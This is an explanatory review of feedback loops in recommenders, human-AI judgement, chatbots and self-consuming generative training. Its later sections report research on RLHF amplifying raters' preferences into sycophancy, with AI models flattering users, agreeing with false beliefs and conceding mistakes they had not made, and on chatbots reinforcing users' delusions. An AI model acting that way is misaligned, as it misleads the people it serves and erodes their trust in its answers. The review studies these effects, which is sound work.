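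Jiang and colleagues call interests *degenerate* if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They prove that interests move to an extreme and stay there if each step is limited in size and, beyond some point, strong interests grow and strong dislikes deepen by at least a fixed amount on average. This happens even if the system recommends items at random, but it happens faster if a perfectly accurate system always shows the current favourites. Adding some random choices to an accurate system can speed it up further by uncovering the items whose appeal grows fastest. Exploration that corrects the system's mistaken estimates can therefore make the change in users' tastes worse. However, the result depends on interest reinforcing itself without limit, so it would not hold for people who get bored of football, for example. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that how real interests develop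 is usually unknown.

A more recent simulation suggests that some narrowing happens even without a recommender. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm to simulate two years of choices. They tested eight recommenders that retrained every month, and varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. At every rate, including never, each person's choices became less varied over time. This may be because the simulated people drew mostly on popular items and their own past choices when choosing for themselves.

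The recommendations had a clearer effect on which items sold. On the Amazon data, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient of sales from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody did. The coefficient runs from 0 if all items sell equally towards 1 if one item takes all the sales. On Last.fm the changes were small. Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often had more varied listening at the end of the two years than those who followed them less, but their variety had still declined over that period. Researchers who only compared heavy and light users of recommendations would have missed the decline, and if they had tracked only heavy users, they might have attributed all of it to the recommender.

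### When badly served users leave

In Jin and colleagues' example, described earlier, a service suited its majority and drove out its minority. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, show that the groups don't have to start out unequal. In one example, a service has a single setting, which it sets to the average of its users' ideals. The ideal is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their ideal, and the share of a group that stays for the next round is e^(−loss).

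Suppose 1,000 new users from each group arrive every round. If the groups are equal, the setting is 0, everyone's loss is 1, 37% stay, and each group remains at 1,582 users. If one group is instead 1% above that size and the other 1% below, the setting moves to 0.01, which lowers the larger group's loss to 0.98 and raises the smaller group's to 1.02. More of the larger group then stay, and the imbalance grows to 1.1%. At first, it keeps growing by about a tenth per round. Eventually the setting suits the larger group almost perfectly, and 98% of the smaller group leave after each round.

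The balance between the two groups would survive if users left more readily. If only e^(−2 × loss) of them stayed, most users in any round would be new arrivals, who come equally from both groups, so a small imbalance would shrink by about a third each round. The new arrivals limit the feedback, as steady outside data does in other loops.

Hashimoto and colleagues also had crowd workers use an autocomplete tool to copy out tweets in African-American or Standard American English, then asked whether they would keep using the tool. They collected 1,000 responses. Training that gave more weight to badly served users raised the share of the minority who would stay from 70% to 85%. But the researchers assigned the dialects, so the workers did not necessarily speak the one they were copying. The later rounds were also simulated from the survey answers, so nobody actually left a real service.

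A fairness rule helps only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. According to *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), rules that seem fair but equalise something else can make a shrinking group shrink faster.

### Evidence from real platforms

Some of the best field evidence of exposure bias comes from a campaign that backfired. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that the platform randomly chose a tenth of its users and raised the clips' ranking scores for them between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by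 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. It rarely showed them any, so it had little evidence that they would watch it. The clips provided that evidence, and the system then recommended more content like them. Its recommendations became more accurate, and people stayed up later, although the campaign was meant to get them to bed earlier.

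Because the platform assigned the boost at random, the boost very probably caused the increase. How it did so is less certain, because the platform did not randomise the retraining. New habits among the users could account for some of the lasting effect, although the change in their feeds fits the retraining explanation. The effect is also surprisingly large for one clip of under thirty seconds, unless the recommender amplified it. About 18% of the boosted group received a clip, compared with 2% of the others. If the increases are averages over the whole boosted group, the effect on people who received a clip because of the boost must have been about six times as large.

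Other platform studies disagree about whether recommendations narrow what people see or think. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a large experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes. They also cite work by Holtz and colleagues (2020) in which recommendations made people's listening less varied. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2015 Facebook study by Bakshy and colleagues, which found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) note that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion.

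These findings can be consistent with the simulations, because the two methods measure different things. A field experiment can show that a change in the feed caused a change in real people's behaviour. But it usually lasts weeks or months, and its participants get recommendations from a model that has learned mostly from everyone else. A null result is therefore good evidence against a large, fast effect on individuals, but weak evidence about the effects of years of retraining on a whole population. A simulation can cover those years and compare outcomes with and without the recommender, but its result may come from its assumptions about how people choose. The theory that tastes become extreme has the least direct support, since it relies on a pattern of reinforcement that the simulations assume.

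### How people pick up an AI's bias

Laboratory experiments can test part of the loop directly. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people in total. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

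The network enlarged the bias because the judgements were inconsistent. If the labels are pure noise and 53% of them are "sad", a network that predicts at random in the same proportions will match 50.2% of them, while one that always predicts "sad" will match 53%. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this when they trained the network on random labels, 53% of them "sad", and it predicted "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same share of "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points.

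Another 50 people then judged new sets. After answering each one, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before meeting the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they were working with it, they chose "more sad" in 56.3% of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that set, and the share reached 61.4% in the last block. The average shift was 0.84 standard deviations (*d* = 0.84), which is conventionally considered large. In a parallel group of 50 people with human partners, the share only went from 50.6% to 51.5%, which could easily be chance (*d* = 0.10, p = 0.48).

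Part of this difference arose because the human partners were less biased than the network. People who had studied others' answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, so there was less bias to pick up. But it also mattered whether people thought their partner was a human or an AI. When the researchers presented the human partners' answers as an AI's, people's bias did grow, to 54.6% in the last block. When they presented the network as a person, its influence fell but didn't disappear.

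The network wasn't retrained on the last group's answers, so the experiment covers only one round of the loop. People moved about 6 points towards a network whose bias was 15 points, or roughly 40% of the way. If later rounds followed the same pattern, people would settle at about 70% "more sad", because a network can't be more biased than answering "sad" every time. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it shows that a loop can strongly reinforce bias and still stop well short of unanimity.

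The influence was smaller in a second task, in which 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points (*d* = 0.28). An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (*d* = 0.32), so the same kind of learning can also make people more accurate. People noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than the biased one's, although the two were equally strong.

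The third experiment had 100 participants and used Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. Participants who saw these pictures chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time beforehand and 38% afterward. Among those who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27% (*d* = 0.46 for the difference between the groups). The researchers don't know how long any of these effects last.

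### When chatbots return people's beliefs to them

Chatbots could spread such a loop across a whole population, because their developers train them on what people write and prefer, and people then learn from their answers. Qiu and colleagues call the feared result *lock-in*, in which a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persists even if it is false. In their mathematical model, one chatbot and N − 1 people all estimate the same quantity. In each round, each person makes a new observation and combines it with the chatbot's estimate, and the chatbot combines the estimates of all the people. The chatbot gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's estimate a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means full trust.

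People in the model don't realise that the chatbot's estimate already contains their own earlier ones, so they count the same evidence again. Each unit of evidence that passes from the people to the chatbot and back returns as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The group eventually finds the right answer if this number is below 1, but becomes certain of a wrong one if it is above 1. With 100 people (N) and both weights (λ₁ and λ₂) at 0.2, the number is about 4, so old evidence roughly quadruples on every round trip and its errors soon outweigh any new observations.

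That low threshold for a chatbot with millions of users depends on the chatbot treating each user as a separate witness whose evidence adds to the total. If it gave all its users combined the weight of one witness, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also mention forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and training that doesn't rely on people's opinions. Trust may be rising, though. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots that flatter and agree with users increase users' trust and dependence.

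Qiu and colleagues simulated this in ordinary language by having 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions on four controversial topics. Each copy consulted an "authority" that had summarised everyone's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulation shows how language models behave when told to trust an authority, and people may change their opinions less readily.

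Their real-world evidence is mixed. It comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over a year. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. Over time, this variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at each of the three points when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as lock-in would predict. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. When the researchers followed the most active individuals, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

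A loop can also form within one person's conversations, without any retraining. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had expressed delusions, often that the chatbot was conscious. A statistical model in which person and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which only the person influenced the chatbot. A delusional message from the person had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot's reply, which halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the person started at less than a quarter of that strength but took almost twice as long to halve, so it was the stronger effect after about two turns. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones.

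The logs came from members of a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and from people referred by the researchers' media contacts, so they can't show how common such loops are. The order of messages is also weaker evidence than an experiment, since something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, could have driven both the user's and the chatbot's messages. Mehta and colleagues consider the experiment that would settle this unethical, because researchers would have to deliberately vary how a chatbot responds to people's delusions.

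## Do generative models trained on model output become more biased?

A chatbot's answers can also shape later models without first changing anyone's beliefs. People post generated text and pictures online, developers collect web pages as training data, and the next model learns partly from the output of earlier ones. This is called *self-consuming training*. Some developers do it on purpose, because generated data are convenient and can protect privacy. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports that a huge public image collection used to train Stable Diffusion already contained AI-generated pictures. Google's researchers began to watermark their translation system's output because they were worried about the system learning from its own translations.

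Repeated rounds of self-consuming training can cause *model collapse*, which is a loss of quality or variety. They can also strengthen a particular bias, so that the output keeps moving in one direction, for example towards one political side. The two problems often occur together, but they have different causes and either can happen alone.

### How variety disappears

Suppose a dataset contains photographs of healthcare workers, 60% labeled "nurse" and 40% labeled "doctor", and nothing in the photographs shows which label is right. A model learns these proportions perfectly and uses them to label 100 new photographs at random. The next model trains only on those 100. If 64 happen to be labeled "nurse", it learns a share of 64%. Nothing corrects the share back to 60%, so it keeps changing at random from model to model until one label disappears, after which no later model can produce it.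 If the whole process were repeated many times, "nurse" would survive in 60% of runs and "doctor" in 40%. The average share of "nurse" labels would stay at 60%, so there is no bias in the statistical sense, even though every run ends with a single label.

Larger samples slow the loss of diversity. With 100 photographs per generation, the chance that two randomly chosen labels differ falls by 1% per generation on average, so it halves in about 69 generations. With 10,000 photographs, halving takes about 6,900 generations. Small groups are the most likely to disappear. If 5% of a dataset shows one group and 95% shows another, the smaller group has a 95% chance of being the one that vanishes. Model collapse can therefore affect groups unequally even when nothing systematically reduces the smaller group's share.

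Alemohammad and colleagues proved a similar result for bell curves. If each curve is fitted to a finite sample from the one before, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. They also trained image generators on the generators' own output, and handwritten digits became illegible by the tenth generation. When the researchers drew samples closer to the typical image, as developers often do to improve quality, the digits stayed legible but lost variety faster. In generated faces, a faint cross-hatched pattern became more prominent with every generation. Chance doesn't explain that pattern, because the error went in the same direction each time.

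Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained a very small language model on 10,000 true logical expressions, such as "not (True and False)", and then trained each later model from scratch on the previous one's output. About 80% of the first model's expressions were true, and by the sixth generation all of them were. But by the 39th generation the models were producing practically the same expression every time, a loss of variety that a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed.

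### Sampling or choosing the likeliest answer

The model in the photograph example labels pictures at random in the proportions it has learned, which is called *sampling*. A model that always gives the most likely answer would label every picture "nurse", so the 60/40 split would become 100/0 in one generation. Like the network that learned to call faces "more sad", it would also be right more often than a model that samples. Sampling at a temperature below 1 has an effect between these two. At 0.8, for example, the model raises the odds of each answer to the power of 1.25, which turns a 60% chance into 62%.

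The table gives the percentage of photographs that the model labels "nurse", ignoring chance variation. In the first three columns, each model trains only on the previous model's labels. In the last two, people provide some of the labels in every round.

| Method | 1st generation | 5th | 10th | Long run, 50% human labels | Long run, 10% human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
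| Temperature 0.8 | 62 | 78 | 98 | 66 | 95 |
| Likeliest answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a general version of this. In every round, people add m new examples to a growing dataset and the current model adds k. Suppose that a model's output is never more than δ further from neutral than its training data. Then however long the loop runs, the output's bias exceeds that of the original human data by at most

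**δ × (m + k) / m**

A model that always overshoots the share of "nurse" in its training data by two percentage points shows why this happens. If 60% of human labels are "nurse" and people provide half of the new labels, the share in the data settles at x, where x is the average of 60 and x + 2. So x is 62%, and the model's output is 64%, four points above the human labels. If people provide only a tenth of the labels, that gap grows to 20 points. If they provide none, the share keeps rising until it reaches 100%.

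Taori and Hashimoto tested this prediction in three settings. An image classifier with skewed labels stayed fairly stable, although it always gave the most likely label. Classifiers that fit their training data perfectly can behave like samplers when they are uncertain, because their outputs reproduce the mix of labels in that data. A system that identifies who is doing what in a photograph amplified gender bias considerably. Language models completing toxic prompts became more toxic and repetitive. Their output was much more stable with sampling than with *beam search*, a method that searches for the most likely sequence of words. Deliberately overfitting the models to their training data made beam search more stable too.

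### Evidence on particular biases

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) examined how such loops affect different groups of people. In one set-up, each classifier learned from labels its predecessor had assigned. In another, each image generator learned from its predecessor's pictures. They could also combine the two and simulate people leaving after a model had served them badly. Accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities could all decline, even when the original dataset was unbiased. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, combining generated pictures with inherited labels reduced accuracy by 15% and eventually eliminated the minority group.

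This fits the arithmetic above, in which small groups are the most likely to disappear. Wyllie and colleagues reduced the harm by filling each training batch with chosen proportions of every combination of group and label, though this requires knowing who belongs to which group. Their experiments used a generator and classifiers trained on the real dataset in place of the original source of pictures and labels, so they measure change from an approximation that may have had its own errors.

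Political bias can grow even when collapse is under control. *Bias Amplification*, the AI-governance company Holistic AI's summary of its own research, describes a test on US political news with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The model's output leaned further to the right with each round of training on its own text. The researchers tried overfitting, keeping some of the original data, and accumulating data from all rounds. None stopped the bias from growing, even when they controlled the collapse. Overfitting had helped Taori and Hashimoto with toxicity and repetition, so a remedy for one bias may not work for another. Holistic AI also found that collapse and the growing bias involved different groups of neurons, and concludes that the two have separate mechanisms.

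*Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024), however, found no consistent amplification. The researchers gradually replaced the real pictures in two standard image datasets, COCO and CC3M, with pictures from Stable Diffusion, and measured bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone as the generated share grew. One plausible reason for the result is that replacing pictures makes a dataset more biased only if the generator is more biased than the pictures being replaced, and collections of web images are already quite skewed. The experiment varied the share of generated pictures rather than the number of successive generators trained on one another's output, so it is weaker evidence about long loops.

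### A newer model's political slant

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, ran the political test on newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained it on 5,000 passages from US news articles, 60% right-leaning and 40% left-leaning. (The paper's main text reverses these figures, but its data table and stated starting ratio both match them.) In each of three further rounds, the model wrote continuations of new passages and then trained on those continuations. The researchers also lowered the left-leaning share of passages in steps, from 40% to 22%, to imitate left-leaning readers leaving a service that worked poorly for them.

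They tested each model on 1,000 articles, half from each side, and used a classifier to judge whether its continuations leaned left or right. For comparison, they trained other models through the same rounds on human-written continuations. The table shows the share of continuations that leaned right, which should be about 0.5 for a neutral model. It covers both training each round from the previous model and training each round from the original one.

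| Starting point and training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model, generated text | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Previous model, human text | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Original model, generated text | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Original model, human text | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

In the first row, the final share is 21.4 percentage points above an even split. Of these, 5.9 were present before the loop began, and another 3.9 also appeared with human text, where only the mix of articles changed. That leaves 11.6 points from training on generated text. Starting again from the original model each time cut this last part to about 4 points, probably because less of the slant carried over between rounds. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test, only fell from 58% to 57%, so a test of this kind would not have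 revealed the problem.

The shrinking left-leaning readership mattered less than the paper's framing suggests. In a test with the older Llama 2, the right-leaning share rose from 0.58 to 0.74 when that readership shrank, and to 0.75 when it stayed constant. The researchers also set the schedule for the decline in readers, so it can't show how real users would react.

The result is somewhat surprising because the models produced their training text by ordinary sampling, at a temperature of 1. By Taori and Hashimoto's reasoning, the slant should have stayed stable if the models had learned it accurately from the articles, so they presumably had not. The measurement may also exaggerate the change, because in the final test the models always chose the most likely next word, which can turn a small shift in probabilities into a large shift in output. The classifier was trained on human-written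 articles, so it may be less reliable on generated text, which became less coherent over the rounds.

### Why the accuracy gap narrowed

In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, self-consuming training narrowed the gap in accuracy between two groups of mathematics problems, easy ones from Chinese school exams and hard ones from international olympiads. The researchers repeatedly trained mathematics models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family on the models' own solutions.

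Overall accuracy fell as well. The test contained 500 problems of each kind, so accuracy on the easy ones equals overall accuracy plus half the gap. Since both fell, the models must have got worse at the easy problems. For example, if accuracy fell from 80% to 60% on easy problems and from 40% to 30% on hard ones, the gap would narrow from 40 points to 30 even though the models did worse on both. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the smaller gap to the lower quality of the generated solutions, so it is hardly an improvement in fairness. A developer who monitored only the gap would have missed the decline in accuracy. Keeping the earlier data preserved more of the models' ability, but also more of the gap.

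### Choosing which outputs to keep

Developers rarely have to train on everything a model produces. Wang and colleagues' remedy for the political slant has the model write at least four continuations of each passage and gives each one a score:

**score = fluency + 3 × similarity**

Each continuation's score is its fluency plus three times its similarity. Fluency runs from 0 to 1. Similarity is 1 if the continuation is close enough to what the human journalist wrote next, and −1 otherwise. A fluent but unfaithful continuation might score 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, while a clumsy but faithful one might score 0.4 + 3 = 3.4, so a faithful continuation always scores higher than an unfaithful one. The method keeps the highest-scoring continuations and takes more of them from passages on the disadvantaged side, using several from the same passage if necessary.

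The scoring method reduced the slant more than any of the four alternatives tested, which were three simpler ways of selecting continuations, plus accumulating old data. Accumulating old data did better in a separate test of whether models came to favour factual over creative writing. The scoring method's weakness is that it compares each continuation with the human original, so a developer who can use it already has human text to train on.

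The training method also seems to matter. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to prefer the more fluent continuation in each pair, without trying to control political bias. Over three rounds, the right-leaning share fell from 0.63 to 0.61 and fluency improved. This was a preliminary test on one task, but it shows that a model can learn from its own output without becoming more slanted.

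When people select the training data, their preferences can have much the same effect as always choosing the most likely answer. Suppose a model produces equal numbers of warm-coloured and cool-coloured pictures, users see them in random pairs, and the next model trains on the ones they pick. If users pick the warm picture 60% of the time when a pair contains one of each, warm pictures make up 55% of the next model's output, 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that if users' preferences stay fixed, a single model in such a loop moves towards whatever they like best. The same process could reduce a bias if users consistently favoured something the model under-represents.

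The effect of selection is harder to predict when several models share data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image generators side by side, one for users who preferred warm colours and one for users who preferred cool ones. A formula based on hue simulated the users' choices. Half of each model's training pictures were real, and the rest were selected model output, some of it from the other model. The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 extra selected pictures per round. This made its pictures warmer if no more than 30% of its generated data came from the cool model. Above that share, the extra selection made them less warm, because much of the model's training data reflected the opposite taste.

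Selecting for a trait can reduce it in the long run, even if each round of selection increases it. Suppose users of model A pick warmer pictures, which also happen to be darker, so each round of selection adds one unit of warmth and removes one unit of brightness. Model B trains on A's pictures, and for every unit of brightness that A loses, B loses half a unit of brightness and 0.6 units of warmth. A then trains on B's pictures before its users select again. A's brightness settles at 2 units below its starting level, since half of −2, minus 1, is −2. Its warmth settles at 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, so choosing warmer pictures has made them slightly colder. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, but with their numbers, repeated training would diverge and never reach the outcome they calculate.

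Users' tastes may also change as they get used to a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with pictures in ten categories. In each round, simulated users picked from a model's pictures, the model trained on their choices, and their preferences then moved a little towards its average picture. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead.

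The users' changing tastes probably contributed little to this. They strongly preferred one category from the beginning, and in each round their preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output. Changing that speed didn't affect which category the model moved towards. The experiment is better evidence of how selection amplifies an existing preference than of how a model and its users might shift each other towards a new one.

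### How much real data is enough?

In Wei and colleagues' simulation, the takeover did not happen when 90% of each round's training pictures were real. The ten categories stayed close to equal, whichever one users had preferred at first. The paper's theorem guarantees a single outcome if there is enough real data, but at the experiment's settings this would require generated pictures to make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. The stability with 10% generated pictures is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain.

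The choice of real data mattered as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep each of four categories above 8% of output, and assigned a higher cost to pictures in those categories. An even mix of real pictures met this goal when it made up 80% of the training data, but not when it made up half. A mix that favoured the four categories met the goal when it made up only a third, at about two-thirds of the cost of the 80% option.

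Hardt offers a simple explanation for the stabilising effect. Suppose that a share λ of each round's training text comes from the latest model, the rest is new human text, and each model learns its data perfectly. Each round then multiplies the difference between the model and the human text by λ. This is the retraining formula from earlier, with human text as the stable signal and λ as the feedback strength. If 10% of the text is human, the difference halves in about seven rounds. The difference still approaches zero if the human share shrinks over time, provided that the shares add up without limit, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. With no human text, λ is 1 and the model doesn't change, as in the sampling row of the table of photograph labels.

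Keeping all the old data makes the correction much slower, because old generated text stays in the pool along with the human text. If the pool starts out as large as one round's additions, and 10% of each addition is human text, then by Hardt's formula it would take about 1,500 rounds to halve the initial difference, instead of seven. Keeping old data is better at preventing a sudden change than at undoing one. In Wang and colleagues' news test, it slowed the rise of the political slant but didn't reverse it, and with Llama 2 it didn't help when each round started from the previous model.

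Hardt assumes unlimited data and ordinary sampling, and real loops may have neither. Alemohammad and colleagues found that reusing a fixed set of real pictures only delayed the decline in quality or variety, while adding enough fresh pictures in every round prevented it. But Briesch and colleagues found that variety still declined, though slowly, when each round added a mix of 10% fresh and 90% generated data to a growing pool. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which may explain much of the difference. In the photograph example, with the same temperature and the same share of human labels, a 60/40 split still ends up at 95/5.

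Real data also carry inherited bias. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, models trained on human articles still ended up at about 0.6, above the neutral 0.5. Fresh human data may also become harder to find. Briesch and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably tell generated text from human writing, and that even people paid to write or label data sometimes use language models to do it.

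## How do training rewards create bias that the data did not contain?

Chatbot developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then *fine-tune* it on examples of good conversations. Finally, they adjust it so that its answers score well on a measure of quality based on people's judgments. This last stage can turn a slight preference among the people who judged the answers into one the model follows almost every time.

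### From raters' choices to a trained model

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The model writes two answers to a question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. The gap between two scores determines how often raters should prefer one answer to the other:

**chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))**

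Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. If they did only this, it would learn to give the top-scoring answer every time, however narrow its lead. So they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is λ times the average, over the answers the model gives, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. Shifting a little probability from one answer to another stops helping only when score − λ × log(new probability / old probability) is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

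**new probability = old probability × exp(score / λ) / a constant**

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose raters prefer agreeable answers to blunt ones 55 to 45, a score gap of about 0.2, and the starting model gives each kind half the time. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the model gives agreeable answers 88% of the time. The raters' preference accounts for 5 points of this 38-point increase, and training added the other 33. The table shows the percentage of agreeable answers after training for other values of λ and other starting models.

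| λ | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 55 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 60 | 86 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 73 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 65 | 88 | 97 |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this kind of training is sure to reproduce the raters' preferences only if λ is 1 and the starting odds are even. Real training only approximates the formula, partly because developers may stop it early.

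Amplification can be helpful. If 55% of raters prefer the correct answer to a factual question, then by the same arithmetic the trained model will be correct 88% of the time. Amplification is harmful when raters lean towards something undesirable, or when the minority's choice was just as reasonable.

### Flattery

The best-studied example is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the older Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

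To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, close to the 55–45 example.

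Training on these preferences had mixed effects. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it gave more biased feedback on work that users said they liked or disliked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But an earlier model repeated users' mistakes less often with *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raters also reward truthfulness, so the result depends on which answers score highest overall.

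In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. For any question, this happens exactly when the average of exp(score/λ) is larger over the answers that agree with the user than over the answers that correct them.

Training can make a model agree with users more often even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user, and all of these score 0. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score −0.1 and 10% are charming enough to score 0.5, for an average of −0.04. With λ = 1, training slightly reduces agreement, to 49.5%. With λ = 0.1, training makes the charming answers much more common, and agreement rises to 94%. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected agreement to fall.

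Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The reward models therefore favored correcting the user on most questions, which may help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results.

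Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the 55–45 example, subtracting 0.2 would keep the share of agreeable answers at 50%. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents agreement from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty requires software that can recognise both the false belief and subtle forms of agreement, and a model could learn to exploit that software's errors. It also doesn't remove any flattery already present before this stage of training.

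### How much flattery comes from preferences?

Most of a model's sycophancy may arise before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, using three tests. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

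Percentage points can understate the effect of training when scores are already high, because there is little room to rise. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, preference training raised Tülu 3's score from 84.8% to 92.0%, which doubles the odds of agreement. But the score fell in four of the other comparisons and stayed the same in one, so this result isn't enough to show that preferences are the main cause in these models. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from a later stage of reinforcement learning that used automatically checkable answers.

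Yang and colleagues recommend choosing training data more carefully from the start, because correcting only the preference stage would miss much of the flattery. However, more advanced models that had gone through preference training wrote a good deal of the example conversations, so some of the flattery could have come indirectly from raters' preferences. Yang and colleagues couldn't check this because the developers of those models don't publish their training data. The results also may not apply to larger models.

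### When raters have good reason to prefer agreement

A chatbot is often right to agree, because users may be correct and can reasonably want sympathy as well as facts. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human preferences and took into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In two of them, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival about nine to eleven percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In the third, Community Alignment, the difference was only 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim.

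Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. The leaning is small, but it can still matter because training can amplify it. In pairs where one answer was more agreeable than the other, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which is more than in the 55–45 example. Some of those answers will have won for other qualities, and the researchers did not train models on the data, so we can't tell from this how much flattery would result.

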